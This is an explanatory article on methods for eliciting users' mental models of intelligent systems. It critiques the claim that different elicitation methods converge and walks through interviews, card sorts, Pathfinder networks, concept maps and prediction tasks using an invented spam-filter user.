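# Eliciting users' mental models of intelligent systems: do different methods reveal the same understanding?

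## Mental models and the claim that ways of eliciting them agree

A mental model of a system is a person's understanding of what the system does and how it works. People use these models to explain what a system has done and to predict what it will do next. The idea comes from cognitive psychology. Researchers in human-computer interaction applied it to calculators and text editors in the 1980s. They now also apply it to intelligent systems, meaning software that uses AI methods to classify, recommend, plan, generate or act, from spam filters to agents that write code.

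A wrong mental model can lead users to make harmful mistakes. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, describe a user who believes that a coding agent cannot read the files named in .gitignore (a list of files that a version-control program should skip). The user may therefore send sensitive data to an outside company by accident. To prevent this, designers have to find out what users believe. Researchers cannot observe beliefs directly, so they use elicitation methods, procedures that get a person to express a mental model in a form others can examine. These include interviews, thinking aloud, diagrams, card sorts, ratings and prediction tests. Researchers who use only one method have to assume that their choice did not decide the result.

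*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) is a widely used guide to evaluating AI systems that give users reasons for their outputs. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues wrote that people can say how they understand a system if a task guides their reflection, and that different elicitation methods can yield matching results. The strength of the second claim depends on what the methods are supposed to agree about.

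### Whose model, and of what

Norman's 1983 chapter *Some Observations on Mental Models* distinguishes four things. The target system, *t*, is the system a person uses. *C(t)* is a conceptual model of that system, which a designer, engineer or teacher devises to be accurate, consistent and complete. *M(t)* is the user's mental model, which develops through use and needs only to work well enough for the user's purposes. *C(M(t))* is the researcher's reconstruction of the user's model, which Norman calls "a model of a model".

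Every published finding about users' mental models concerns *C(M(t))*. Researchers infer *M(t)* from evidence such as transcripts, diagrams and test scores, and the inference can be wrong even when the participant is candid. In *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, a report for the US National Research Council, Carroll and Olson (1987) distinguish descriptive models, which approximate what the user knows, from prescriptive models, which set out what the user should know. They also list evidence "that people have and use mental models" among the things the field still needed to produce.

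Norman's observations show why the inference is hard. He watched experienced users solve arithmetic problems on hand-held calculators while they thought aloud, and questioned them afterwards. They pressed CLEAR several times, even on machines that did not need clearing. One explanation was that a press is sometimes missed. Another was that the calculator has several registers and the later presses clear the others, which was true of one of the machines. Someone with only a log of keystrokes could not have told these beliefs apart, which is a good reason to ask people.

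Norman's account of mental models weakens the case for expecting different methods to agree. He concluded that most people's understanding of their devices is meagre, imprecise and full of gaps and inconsistencies, and that people often doubt knowledge that is complete and correct. They also forget details and confuse similar machines. Carroll and Olson allow that one person may hold several representations of the same system at different levels of abstraction. If so, two methods can disagree because the person has no single settled model for both to find.

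It can also be unclear which system a user's mental model describes. A chatbot user deals with an application, a language model that a company has adapted for it, and the general model on which the adapted one is based. *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (2023) notes that the unclear boundaries between these could muddle people's models of the whole. A user who describes "the AI" in an interview and predicts the application's behaviour in a test may have two different things in mind.

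### What a system does and how it works inside

Functional understanding is knowing what a system can do and how to use it. A driver who uses a phone for directions has this understanding if they know that typing in an address produces a route, that a voice announces the turns, and that a missed turn brings up a new route. Structural understanding is knowing how and why the system works. In an explanation written for Hoffman and colleagues, experts described the structure roughly as follows. Satellites locate the phone. A map service takes the phone's position and the destination, and a computer works out a route from distance, traffic and other variables, then sends the instructions back to the phone. The service keeps tracking the car and gives each instruction as the car approaches that step.

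The two kinds of understanding usually lead to the same behaviour, but they produce different expectations when the mobile connection drops. A driver who knows that the route comes from a distant computer will expect stale traffic information and perhaps no new route after a wrong turn, while one who thinks the phone does everything itself will not. (Apps that store their maps on the phone behave differently.) *Mental models*, a set of course notes from the University of California, Irvine, makes the general point that functional models serve well in everyday use, while structural models help when something breaks down but are hard to acquire from use alone.

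A method can therefore elicit one kind of understanding and miss the other. Asking drivers to show how they reach an address elicits functional knowledge, while asking them where the route comes from elicits structural knowledge or shows that they lack it. A mismatch between the two answers would not be surprising, and it would not mean that either method was faulty.

Researchers also disagree about how much the term "mental model" covers. Carroll and Olson reserve it for knowledge of a system's components, their connections and the processes that change them. For them, a user who has memorised a sequence of commands, or who knows which of several procedures suits a task, has useful knowledge but not yet a mental model. The user must also be able to "run" the model by imagining an action and working out what would happen. Research on teams uses a different definition. *Evaluating shared mental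 model measures* treats mental models as organised knowledge, meaning a set of concepts and the associations among them. A driver could associate traffic with arrival time as strongly as an expert does without knowing what happens when the signal fails.

How researchers define a mental model tends to shape which method they choose. Ratings of how closely concepts are related suit the view of a model as a web of associations, and prediction tests suit the view of a model as something a person can run in their head. Sanchez and colleagues observe that each method rests on its own assumptions about what a mental model is, which makes results hard to compare. Their proposal for a workshop at a 2027 conference on intelligent user interfaces lists as an open question whether researchers can meaningfully compare elicitations within and across studies. The wider definition, which covers both what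 a system does and how it works, has the advantage of leaving that question open.

### Reliability and validity

Psychologists judge a measure by its reliability and validity. Reliability is how consistent the results are when someone repeats the measurement or a second person scores the same material. Validity is how well the results represent what the researcher meant to measure. Evans, Jentsch and Hitt (2001) pointed out in *Mental Model Assessments* that the reliability and validity of methods for eliciting knowledge remained in question, even as applied psychologists increasingly used these methods.

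Three kinds of validity matter here:

- Convergent validity is the degree to which different methods meant to measure the same thing agree. If an interview and a diagram both capture how well drivers understand route planning, the drivers who do well on one should do well on the other.
- Discriminant validity is the degree to which measures of different things stay distinct, even when the method is the same. A questionnaire on understanding and a questionnaire on liking should not produce near-identical scores merely because both are questionnaires.
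- Predictive validity is the degree to which a measure forecasts later behaviour or performance, such as what a driver does when the connection fails.

A study of teams shows how researchers test them together. *Mental Model Metrics and Team Adaptability* (2010) compares networks of concepts, priority rankings and importance ratings as ways of measuring two properties: how similar team members' models are, and how good the models are. Crossing the properties with the methods gives a table of correlations. In such a table, similarity as measured by networks should correlate more strongly with similarity as measured by rankings than with quality as measured by networks. If the pattern runs the other way, the scores depend more on the method than on the thing the researchers wanted to know about. (The term has a second use that can mislead. Hoffman and colleagues report "discriminant validity"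 for a questionnaire on satisfaction with explanations because eight volunteers tended to rate good explanations above bad ones. That is worth knowing about the questionnaire, but it does not show that satisfaction is distinct from understanding.)

Reliability puts a ceiling on convergence. In classical test theory, where the random errors of two measures are independent of each other, the expected relation is:

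observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Suppose an interview score has a reliability of 0.6 and a diagram score has a reliability of 0.7. Even if both measured exactly the same understanding, they would correlate at about 0.65. A low correlation can therefore mean that the two methods measure different things or that one of them is noisy, and readers cannot tell which unless the study reports reliability.

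High agreement between methods does not show that a user's mental model is correct. A driver might believe that the phone always picks the shortest route, say so in an interview, draw a diagram in which distance alone determines the route, and predict the shortest road in every test case. The methods would agree perfectly, but the belief would be false because the route also depends on traffic. In Norman's symbols, testing for convergence means comparing one *C(M(t))* with another. To test correctness, a researcher has to separately compare *M(t)* with the system, or with a good *C(t)*. Hoffman and colleagues suggest, for instance, calculating what share of the concepts and relations in an expert's explanation also appears in the user's.

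Agreement between methods may not show that their reconstructions of a user's model are faithful. A participant who remembers an earlier answer may repeat it to be consistent, and two tasks that supply the same list of terms may both elicit the researcher's vocabulary. A user's confidence shouldn't be counted as a second measure of the model either. In *Dynamics of Mental Models*, a study of people who encountered a robot in everyday surroundings, Gebellí, Garell and colleagues (2025) distinguish the accuracy of users' models from how well users think they understand, and hypothesize that the two may diverge.

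### The claim and its citations

The claim first appears in a part of the 2018 paper headed "Empirical Assertions". Hoffman and colleagues start from what they call a consensus that researchers can infer mental models from empirical evidence. They concede that people may leave out parts of what they understand and express the rest badly, but say that with enough "scaffolding by some method of guided task reflection", a person can explain their understanding of an event or system, including the concepts and principles behind it. Guided task reflection means having a person carry out or watch a task and then explain, with prompts or a replay, what happened and why. They then say there is sufficient evidence to conclude that "different methods for eliciting mental models can ...".

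In 2023, the same four authors, Hoffman, Mueller, Klein and Litman, published a journal version, *Measures for explainable AI*. *Measures for explainable AI* keeps the wording almost unchanged and moves the sentence on convergence ahead of the one on reflection. It adds that people's mental models are rarely complete and coherent, or even consistently correct. It also adds evidence on reflection, from studies in which participants watched a replay of a strategy game between software agents, predicted an agent's next action at each pause, and then explained their reasoning. It gives the same evidence for convergence as the 2018 version.

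The only evidence given for the claim is two citations, "Evans et al., 2001" and "van der Veer and Melguzio, 2003". In the reference lists, the 2001 item is a conference paper subtitled "Is there convergence among different methods?" Evans and colleagues found very low convergence among the methods they compared. Their paper gives at most very weak support for the word "can" in the claim, and on a plain reading it is evidence against the claim.

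The 2003 item is "Mental models", a chapter by van der Veer and Puerta Melguizo in *The Human-Computer Interaction Handbook*. (Both reference lists misspell the second author's surname.) Hoffman and colleagues call it a review article, and elsewhere they cite it for card sorting and for teach-back, in which a person explains a system as if teaching it to someone else. They give no result from it on convergence, such as which methods agreed, in whom, or how closely. It is unclear from the citation whether the chapter reports its own comparison of methods, describes someone else's, or only recommends combining methods, so it cannot offset the negative finding cited beside it.

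The two papers are more cautious in their advice. Both recommend that anyone evaluating users' mental models of explainable AI use more than one elicitation method, because performance on one type of task "might not align" with performance on another. *Measures for explainable AI* cites a 2002 study by St-Cyr and Burns in which better diagrams were not associated with better predictions. It also cites a 1988 paper by Berry and Broadbent to support the point that people can control a simulated industrial process well with a limited or even incorrect understanding of it. This advice is compatible with the claim only if "can converge" means that methods sometimes agree, because if they usually agreed, a second method would give participants more work and add little information.

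### Four versions of the claim

Readers can take away quite different things from those few sentences. In rising order of ambition:

1. People can report something informative about how they understand a system.
2. Guidance, such as a task, a replay or a set of prompts, improves the report.
3. Different elicitation methods sometimes agree.
4. Elicitation methods are interchangeable, so that a researcher may pick whichever is cheapest.

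The order is one of ambition and not strictly of logic. Methods could agree now and then even if guidance did nothing at all.

The claim that people can report something informative is modest. It requires only that a researcher learn something from a driver's account about the driver's beliefs or likely behaviour that the researcher could not have guessed. The account can be incomplete and the beliefs can be false. Norman's calculator users meet this requirement when they explain why they press a key twice, provided that the explanation is their actual reason and not one they made up when asked.

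Testing the claim that guidance improves users' reports requires a comparison with people who explained the system without it. Useful comments from participants who have watched a replay show only that guided reports can be useful. "Improves" is also ambiguous, since a guided report might be longer, closer to what the person believed beforehand, or closer to how the system works. Hoffman and colleagues count the learning value of explaining something to oneself as a strength of reflection. That is a strength in teaching, but for someone trying to record what a user already thought, it is a source of reactivity, a change in thinking caused by measuring it, because the questions may have helped to build the model the user reports. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) warn in their literature review, *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, that experimental procedures tacitly impose a burden of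 self-explanation on users.

Taken literally, "can converge" means that methods sometimes agree. One pair of methods that matched, for one system and one group of people, would be enough to establish this. The claim is therefore almost impossible to refute, and it is of little help to a researcher choosing a method, who needs to know which methods agree, on what kind of understanding, and how closely.

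A researcher who compares an interview study of one system with a card-sorting study of another tacitly assumes that the two methods are interchangeable. For that to be true, the methods would have to agree closely across people and systems and predict behaviour equally well. Hoffman and colleagues do not claim that methods are interchangeable. They suggest giving elicitation tasks to a representative 10 to 12 participants. If the quality of the participants' mental models lines up with their performance, later studies might use performance as a stand-in for the analysis of mental models. Both papers also say that researchers should test whether a measure of performance also measures the quality of a user's mental model, rather than assume that it does.

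## How the main elicitation methods work

Researchers infer a participant's mental model in three steps. First they elicit material, such as talk, piles of cards or ratings. Then they represent it in a form they can inspect, such as a coded transcript or a network. Finally they evaluate it, often against an expert's account. Johnson and Goldsmith (1992), in *Structural Assessment of Knowledge and Skill*, set out these steps for classroom tests, and *Team mental models* (2000), a review of methods for studying teams, makes a similar division. Two studies can give participants the same task and still reach different results because the researchers represented or evaluated the material differently.

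Sanchez and colleagues sort the methods now used with AI systems into four groups. The first is interviews and open-text questions, where the researcher leads the discussion, and the second is think-aloud and teach-back, where the participant leads. The third, comprehension scales and prediction tests, collects structured judgements. The fourth, drawing and card sorting, collects things participants have made or arranged.

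Ines, an invented user, finds a supplier's invoice in her spam folder and clicks "Not spam". She believes the filter learns from the click to trust the supplier's address. The filter does learn from such clicks, but it learns about the wording of the message as well as the address. Suppose several researchers study Ines on the same day, each with a different method, and her belief does not change between sessions.

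### Talking during a task and after it

In a think-aloud session, participants say whatever comes to mind while they work, and the researcher records and transcribes it. Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, did this with 640 people solving arithmetic puzzles in which they had to combine four given numbers to make 24. Participants practised on two easy puzzles first. Every 20 seconds, software checked how much they had been speaking and prompted those who had said little to say more. After each puzzle, participants rated how fully they had voiced their thoughts, and anyone who answered 3 or lower out of 5 got another reminder. Participants were reminded to keep talking but were not asked to give reasons, which is the main difference between thinking aloud and answering an interviewer.

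Researchers analyze a transcript by coding it, which means sorting its parts into categories or steps. Wurgaft and colleagues turned each transcript into a graph of the numbers a person was working with and the operations they tried. Human coders needed about eight and a quarter hours for 50 transcripts. At that pace, all 4,947 usable transcripts would have taken 816 hours. A language model coded the full set in under two hours for $74, although it agreed with the human coders less closely than they agreed with each other. Arithmetic puzzles are probably an easy case because a person can do only a limited number of things with four numbers. Remarks about a spam filter don't divide as neatly into steps, and the coders have to decide what the categories are.

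People also leave things out. Despite all the reminders, Wurgaft and colleagues discarded 1,240 of their 6,400 recordings because the transcripts contained nothing relevant to the task. Ines might say only "There's the invoice. Not spam. Good." A researcher would learn that she can spot and correct an error, but not that she expects the filter to learn from the correction. She has clicked the button so often that she no longer thinks about why, so her silence isn't evidence that she lacks this belief.

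One remedy is to ask questions as the person works. Mueller and colleagues note that researchers typically learn about users' models of computer systems from structured interviews, or by asking similar questions about what people are thinking while they do something else, such as searching the web. Asking during the task lets the researcher probe a particular belief, but it interrupts the person's work.

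In guided task reflection, the questions come after the task. A researcher might replay a recording of Ines's screen, pause it at the click and ask what the click did. "It tells the filter that mail from this address is fine," she says, which shows the researcher that she thinks the address matters. In cued retrospection, the researcher asks the participant prepared questions straight after the task. *Measures for explainable AI* suggests asking for the main components or steps of the algorithm, and for situations in which it might go wrong. Ines might answer that an invoice from a new address would land in spam again. This goes further than her earlier answer, because it implies that the wording does not count.

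In addition to predicting and explaining, participants in the replay studies with a strategy game described what the agent had done and, in one experiment, what they took to be errors in its reasoning. Combining questions this way gives researchers several kinds of answer about the same moment. But the researchers choose the moments, so a belief that matters at another point in the game may never come up.

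The questions may also have helped Ines form the belief. She may have held it for years or worked it out while looking at the paused screen, and the transcript would be the same either way.

### Interviews and teach-back

In a structured interview, every participant gets the same prepared questions. The order of the questions can affect the answers. *Coral* (2026) is a study of how blind and low-vision screen reader users understand changing interfaces. Its interviewers first asked participants about their experience, such as what they do to learn an unfamiliar website. They asked what mental model participants had of websites and apps later, to avoid planting the idea early. If participants did not know the term, the interviewers asked how they might picture or structure an interface in their mind. The researchers then inferred mental models from what participants had said about navigation,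 expectations and reasoning.

Researchers usually analyze interviews by coding them for themes. For *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026), a study of how people brief AI systems and human colleagues on long projects, two researchers independently coded the recordings and transcripts over two rounds, drawing their categories from the material instead of fixing them beforehand. An early category was "assumptions about AI's capabilities and limitations", and the finished analysis describes four mental models, of the AI's reasoning, agency, knowledge and capacity. Such findings can be rich, but they describe patterns across a group and don't give each participant a score that a researcher could correlate with results from a diagram or a test.

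Ines's answer depends on how the interviewer words the question. If the interviewer asks how the filter decides what is spam, she says "Mostly by who it's from" and does not mention clicks. If the interviewer asks whether the filter learns when she clicks "Not spam", she says yes. Her colleague Omar would also say yes, but he thinks the click only adds the sender to a list of approved addresses, and that the filter still judges everyone else's mail by its wording. A follow-up question would reveal the difference if the interviewer thought to ask it. *Measures for explainable AI* lists dependence on the interviewer's skill as the method's main weakness.

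Teach-back can be spoken or written, and researchers code the explanation. Ines writes a note for a new employee: "If something good ends up in spam, click Not spam. You have to train it." Her own word, "train", expresses the idea that the filter learns, which did not come up in the think-aloud session. The note doesn't mention the address, perhaps because a new employee has no use for it. Ines may also have left out any doubts, because people tend not to put doubts into instructions.

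Researchers can influence this by telling participants who the listener is and whether to explain how to use the filter or why clicking helps. *Measures for explainable AI* treats teach-back and self-explanation as one task and calls it similar to retrospection. The tasks overlap, but someone explaining a filter to a beginner selects what to say and simplifies it, which someone retracing their own reasoning need not do.

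### Card sorting

In card sorting, each participant gets a set of cards with a concept on each and puts the cards that belong together into piles. The researcher records the piles and often asks the participant to name them. One simple way to quantify the piles is to score each pair of cards 1 if they share a pile and 0 if they do not. A pair's average score across a group is the proportion of participants who put those two concepts together.

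Ines gets six cards to sort. She puts the "Not spam" click, the "Report spam" click and adding a contact in one pile, which she calls "things I do". She puts the sender's address, the wording and the attachments in the other, which she calls "things the filter looks at". The piles are sensible, but they don't show her belief about learning, because that belief connects a card in one pile with a card in the other. If the researcher had asked her to group the cards by what changes the filter's behaviour, the clicks would have gone together for a different reason. *Measures for explainable AI* warns that card sorts can yield sparse data about concepts, events and processes.

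Hoffman and colleagues listed card sorting and Pathfinder as one method in 2018 because both use people's judgments of how similar concepts are. But the two collect those judgments differently. When each card can go into only one pile, a person who puts A with B and B with C must also put A with C, even if they don't think the two are related. Someone who rates each pair separately can rate A as close to B and B as close to C, but A as distant from C.

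### Relatedness ratings and Pathfinder networks

For relatedness ratings, participants rate numerically how closely each pair of listed concepts is related. Trumpower, Sharara and Goldsmith (2010), in *Specificity of Structural Assessment of Knowledge*, give typical instructions. Participants are told that terms can be related in many ways, for instance by category, use or time, and that "bird" and "nest" are highly related. They are asked to spend no more than 10 to 15 seconds on each pair because the researchers want first impressions.

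With *n* concepts there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Johnson and Goldsmith usually used 24 concepts, which makes 276 pairs and about 45 minutes of work for most students. They consider it an advantage that the method does not require people to have conscious access to everything they know. They found that fast, intuitive ratings may be more reliable and valid than ratings made without a time limit.

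A page of ratings is hard to read, so researchers often reduce it to a Pathfinder network, a diagram that keeps only the strongest links between concepts. Schvaneveldt, Durso and Dearholt (1989), in *Network Structures in Proximity Data*, describe the procedure. It begins by turning ratings into distances, so that closely related concepts are a short distance apart. *Pathfinder Networks*, a page of questions and answers about the software, gives the conversion:

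distance = highest rating − rating + lowest rating

The software then compares the direct link between two concepts with every indirect route through other concepts, and keeps the direct link only if no indirect route is shorter. With the usual settings, a route is as long as its longest step. The general formula for length is (*w*₁^r + *w*₂^r + …)^(1/r), where the *w*s are the lengths of the steps and r is a setting. When r is 1, the formula adds the steps, and as r approaches infinity, the result becomes the longest step. A second setting, q, limits the number of steps in a route, but its usual value of *n* − 1, where *n* is the number of concepts, sets no real limit. *Pathfinder 9.0*, the software's manual, recommends an infinite r for ordinal ratings, where a 6 means more related than a 3 but not necessarily twice as related. Adding steps would require ratings with a true zero and equal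 units, which people's ratings seldom have.

Suppose Ines and Omar rate how related each pair of four concepts is, from 1 (unrelated) to 7 (highly related). The concepts are the "Not spam" click, the filter, the sender's address and the wording of the message. The distance between two concepts is 8 minus their rating.

| Pair | Ines: rating | Distance | Best detour | Kept? | Omar: rating | Distance | Best detour | Kept? |
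|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| click–filter | 7 | 1 | 3 | yes | 3 | 5 | 4 | no |
| filter–address | 6 | 2 | 3 | yes | 4 | 4 | 5 | yes |
| click–address | 5 | 3 | 2 | no | 7 | 1 | 5 | yes |
| filter–wording | 3 | 5 | 6 | yes | 6 | 2 | 6 | yes |
| address–wording | 2 | 6 | 5 | no | 2 | 6 | 4 | no |
| click–wording | 1 | 7 | 5 | no | 1 | 7 | 4 | no |

Ines's direct distance from click to address is 3. The path through the filter has steps of 1 and 2, and its length is that of the longest step, 2. Because this path is shorter, the direct link is removed. Her final network has the filter in the middle, linked to the click, the address and the wording. Omar's network is a chain from click to address to filter to wording.

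Ines's network is a slightly odd picture of what she thinks. It omits the link between click and address, which is central to her belief and which she rated 5 out of 7. It keeps the link between filter and wording because every other path to "wording" is worse, even though she rated that pair only 3, thinking that wording has little effect on the filter. As Trumpower and colleagues explain, whether a link stays depends on its rating relative to the others. And since every pair has a rating, each concept must have at least one link, however little the person thinks it matters.

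To compare two networks, researchers divide the number of links they share by the number of different links found in either:

S = C / (L₁ + L₂ − C)

Here C is the number of shared links, and L₁ and L₂ are the numbers of links in the two networks. Ines and Omar share filter–address and filter–wording, so S = 2 / (3 + 3 − 2) = 0.5. A score of 1 would mean identical networks and 0 would mean no links in common. The apparently moderate agreement between Ines and Omar could easily be due to chance, because four concepts allow only six possible links. If the links fell at random, two networks of three links each would share at least two links half the time. The Pathfinder software reports this probability for that reason.

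Johnson and Goldsmith use a different score, closeness, which compares the neighbours of each concept. In Ines's network the filter's neighbours are click, address and wording, and in Omar's they are address and wording. Two out of three are shared, which gives 0.67. The same calculation gives 0 for click, 0.5 for address and 1 for wording, and the average of the four is 0.54. The most direct comparison, a correlation between the two sets of raw ratings, comes to 0.40. Johnson and Goldsmith found that closeness predicted students' exam results better than such correlations did, though they add that other measures might do better in other subjects. (Readers have to watch the labels. Johnson and Goldsmith call closeness C, while Politowicz, Sato and colleagues (2022), in *Pathfinder Networks for Measuring Operator Mental Model Structure*, give the name "C statistic" to the ratio that the software's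 own page calls S.)

A single score cannot show where two people differ. Trumpower and colleagues imagine two students whose networks each lack one of an expert network's seven links. One is missing a link about within-subjects designs and the other a link about between-subjects designs. Both score 6/7, or 0.86, but they would presumably make different mistakes. The links also have no labels, and they have a direction only if people rate a pair in both orders and give different ratings. Ines's link between click and filter could mean that the click teaches the filter, that the filter prompts the click, or that the two merely appear on the same screen.

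Researchers can check whether the ratings are dependable by measuring their coherence, which is high when concepts that a person rates as close also have similar ratings with every other concept. A coherence below 0.15 may mean that the person did not take the task seriously or did not understand the concepts. Researchers can also collect ratings of the same pair twice. Politowicz and colleagues did this with 48 students who had read about a fictitious autopilot, and the two ratings differed for more than half of the pairs, by about 0.8 points averaged over all pairs. They sensibly used the mean of the two, but most studies collect only one rating per pair.

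### Concept maps and causal maps

To make a concept map, a participant writes concepts in boxes, joins them with lines and labels each line with the relation. Researchers may supply the concepts or let the participant choose them. Ines draws an arrow from "Not spam click" to "filter" and labels it "teaches". She draws another from "filter" to "sender's address" and labels it "learns to trust". Her map shows both halves of her belief and their direction, which her card piles and Pathfinder network did not.

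Trumpower and colleagues pointed out that people need training before they can make concept maps, and need the words to label their links, whereas almost anyone can rate pairs after seeing a few everyday examples. Mapmakers also see the whole structure as they build it, so they may prefer a neat hierarchy to a messier structure that is closer to what they think. Raters can hardly work out in their heads what network their ratings will produce. Trumpower and colleagues wrote that it still had to be tested whether these differences make one method more valid than the other.

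Ines's map does not show whether she thinks one click is enough or the filter needs ten, because she had no reason to write this on an arrow. A missing link is also ambiguous. She may believe the filter ignores attachments, or she may have run out of time or paper.

A causal map is a stricter kind of concept map in which every arrow stands for cause and effect. The boxes usually hold things that can rise or fall, and a plus or minus on each arrow shows the direction of the effect. Ines would have to rephrase her belief to say that more "Not spam" clicks increase the filter's trust in the supplier (plus), and that more trust reduces the chance that the next invoice lands in spam (minus). A researcher can follow the signs to work out what she ought to expect, which suits the view of a mental model as something a person can run. The map can't show anything she knows that isn't about cause and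 effect, such as where the spam folder is.

### Prediction tasks

In a prediction task, the researcher presents cases, asks participants what the system will do in each, and scores their answers against the system's actual behavior. This scoring doesn't require judging whether a participant's statement is close enough to an expert's. The researcher must still choose the cases, and *Measures for explainable AI* says this choice needs a clear rationale.

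Ines gets three cases, all set in the week after her click:

- The supplier sends another invoice. She predicts the inbox, and she is right.
- A different company sends an almost identical invoice. She predicts spam. The filter has learned from the wording and delivers it to the inbox.
- Someone breaks into the supplier's account and uses it to send out news of a lottery prize. She predicts the inbox. The filter weighs the wording too and sends the message to spam.

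She scores one out of three. She would have scored three with the same belief if the researcher had used ordinary invoices from the supplier. Both scores are valid. The easy cases measure whether she understands the filter well enough for a normal week, and the hard ones measure whether she knows what it takes into account.

Omar would make the same three predictions as Ines. He expects the supplier's messages to get through because the address is now on a list, and he expects the other company's invoice to go to spam because its wording has not changed. A researcher who saw only the predictions could not tell his belief from hers. *Measures for explainable AI* therefore recommends that participants also rate their confidence and explain each prediction in their own words. The explanations would show how the two beliefs differ, but someone would have to code them, which would remove much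 of the method's speed.

### Judging a ready-made explanation

Participants can also react to an explanation that someone else has written. In ShadowBox Lite, a method from Klein and Borders, participants read a question and a proposed answer, and list the answer's good and bad points. They then compare their list with an expert's.

Suppose the proposed answer is that clicking "Not spam" makes the filter less suspicious of the words in that message. Ines writes that the filter does learn from clicks, but that it goes by the sender's address, not the words. Her reply shows that she is right about the clicks and mistaken about the address. She might never have mentioned the words if the proposed answer hadn't. Because the expert's list is meant to prompt insights, a researcher who wants to know what Ines thought beforehand has to collect her list before she sees the expert's.

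The nearest-neighbour task is quicker still. The participant picks the explanation or diagram that best fits their beliefs. Ines picks "the filter learns about senders" over "it learns about words" and "it does not learn at all". If her option is missing, she has to pick something she does not believe, and the data will not show her reluctance. A plausible option may also appeal to people who had no view before they read it, which is more likely if they overestimate how well they understand the system.

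In glitch detection, the researcher plants errors in an explanation and asks the participant to find them. If the planted error is that the filter learns only about senders, Ines will miss it because she agrees with it. A careless reader would miss it too. *Measures for explainable AI* mentions another difficulty, "knowledge shields", which are the arguments people use to protect a simplified understanding from contrary evidence. Someone who notices a conflict between the text and their own view may explain it away instead of reporting it.

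### Turning words and diagrams into propositions

Researchers can break talk, written explanations and maps down into propositions, short statements that join concepts by a relation. Hoffman and colleagues illustrate this with an expert's explanation of a car's cruise control. A control unit detects the rotation of the drive shaft from a magnet mounted on it, and uses this to calculate the car's speed. The unit also controls an electric motor connected to the accelerator linkage, and the cruise control adjusts the engine speed until someone disengages it. Hoffman and colleagues count ten concepts in the explanation (such as drive shaft rotation and car speed), seven relations (such as "mounted on") and six propositions (such as "Magnet is mounted on the drive shaft").

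The percentage of each that a user's explanation shares with the expert's is supposed to indicate how complete the user's mental model is, but Hoffman and colleagues do not say what to divide by. Suppose a driver offers four propositions, three of which match the expert's. Dividing three by the expert's total of six gives 50 per cent, a measure of completeness, while dividing by the driver's four gives 75 per cent, the share of the driver's propositions that the expert would accept. Scores on the three counts can also differ. A driver who names all ten concepts but connects them wrongly would score 100 per cent on concepts and possibly zero on propositions.

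Coders have to use judgement even in this simple example. The sample participant wrote that the unit "has to know how fast the car is going". This is close to the expert's proposition that the control unit calculates the car's speed, but a strict coder might reject it because it doesn't say how the unit gets the speed. The participant also objected, "I do not think the cruise control detects the engine speed", though the expert never said it does. A coder could count this as an error about cruise control, count it as a misreading of the text, or ignore it. Studies that rely on such coding need two people to code independently, so that readers can see how often they agree.

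Ines's scores would also depend on which of her answers a coder received. Suppose the designers' account of the filter has four propositions: clicks teach the filter, it learns about addresses, it learns about wording, and it sends suspicious messages to the spam folder. Her concept map contains two of the four and scores 50 per cent, while her note to the new employee contains one and scores 25 per cent. The scores differ even though the coder applied the same rule to the same belief and neither answer contained anything false.

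### Concepts, relations and scorers

If the researcher supplies the concepts, everyone's answers cover the same concepts and are easy to compare, but participants cannot leave out one that means nothing to them. Politowicz and colleagues included "landing gear" among their eight autopilot concepts, although the training slides never mentioned it. Every student had to rate it against the other seven, and Pathfinder had to link it to at least one of them, whereas in an interview a student could have left it out. Politowicz and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Rowe and Cooke that used both approaches. In a "laddering" interview, participants listed a system's components and connections from memory, and for the ratings they worked from eleven components that the researchers had chosen.

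The length of the list matters too. In a course on experimental design, Johnson and Goldsmith found that the correlation between students' ratings and their course performance rose from 0.15 with five concepts to 0.74 with thirty. They took the concepts from the glossaries and indexes of textbooks and checked them with the course instructor. Researchers can hold the vocabulary constant when they compare methods. Evans and colleagues used the same twenty driving terms for ratings, concept maps and card sorts, so different word lists cannot explain the low agreement they found.

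Participants also need to know what kind of relation the researcher has in mind. The "Not spam" and "Report spam" buttons are similar because both correct the filter, but they have opposite effects. Ines opens the spam folder just before she clicks "Not spam", but opening the folder teaches the filter nothing. She believes the click affects the arrival of next month's invoice, though the two events are neither similar nor close in time. Instructions that allow any kind of relation, as those of Trumpower and colleagues do, let people mix similarity, sequence and cause. Two participants can then give a pair the same rating for different reasons, or different ratings while agreeing about how the system works.

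Finally, researchers have to decide what counts as a good answer. Johnson and Goldsmith usually predicted exam scores better when they compared students with the average of several experts than with the course's instructor. Politowicz and colleagues had no expert and built their reference network from the fuller of their two sets of training slides. Students who had read the fuller slides shared an average of 5.2 links with this network, compared with 4.4 for the other students. Their overlap scores, which also fall with every extra link a student has, were 0.37 against 0.32, a difference that was not statistically significant. The choice of measure therefore affected whether the fuller training seemed to bring students closer to the intended model.

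## Experiments on reporting one's own reasoning

When a researcher pauses a replay and asks Ines why she clicked "Not spam", her answer is useful only if people can accurately say why they do things. Psychologists have tested this by influencing people's behaviour in a known way and then asking them to explain it. Only some of the results apply to a user describing a spam filter, because explaining why you clicked is a different task from explaining what the click does.

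### Explaining one's own behaviour

Nisbett and Wilson, in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), describe a study presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 passers-by said which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the interviewers asked whether position might have had an effect, virtually everyone said no.

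In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words. Learning "ocean–moon" made them more likely to answer "Tide" when they later had to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, the share of students giving the expected answer doubled from 10 to 20 per cent. When the researchers asked why they had said Tide, students mentioned the box or their mother's shopping and almost never the word pair, although nearly all of them could still remember it. When the researchers suggested that the pairs had influenced them, about a third agreed that this was probably true. But for some answers nobody reported an influence, and for others far more students reported one than the pairs had probably affected.

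People also reported influences that did not exist. In a third experiment, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read it without a passage about the baby's messy crib, some without a physical description of the baby, and some without either. The cuts made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, yet 86 per cent of those who had read the crib passage said it had increased that impact. Students whose version lacked the crib passage predicted that it would have much the same effect.

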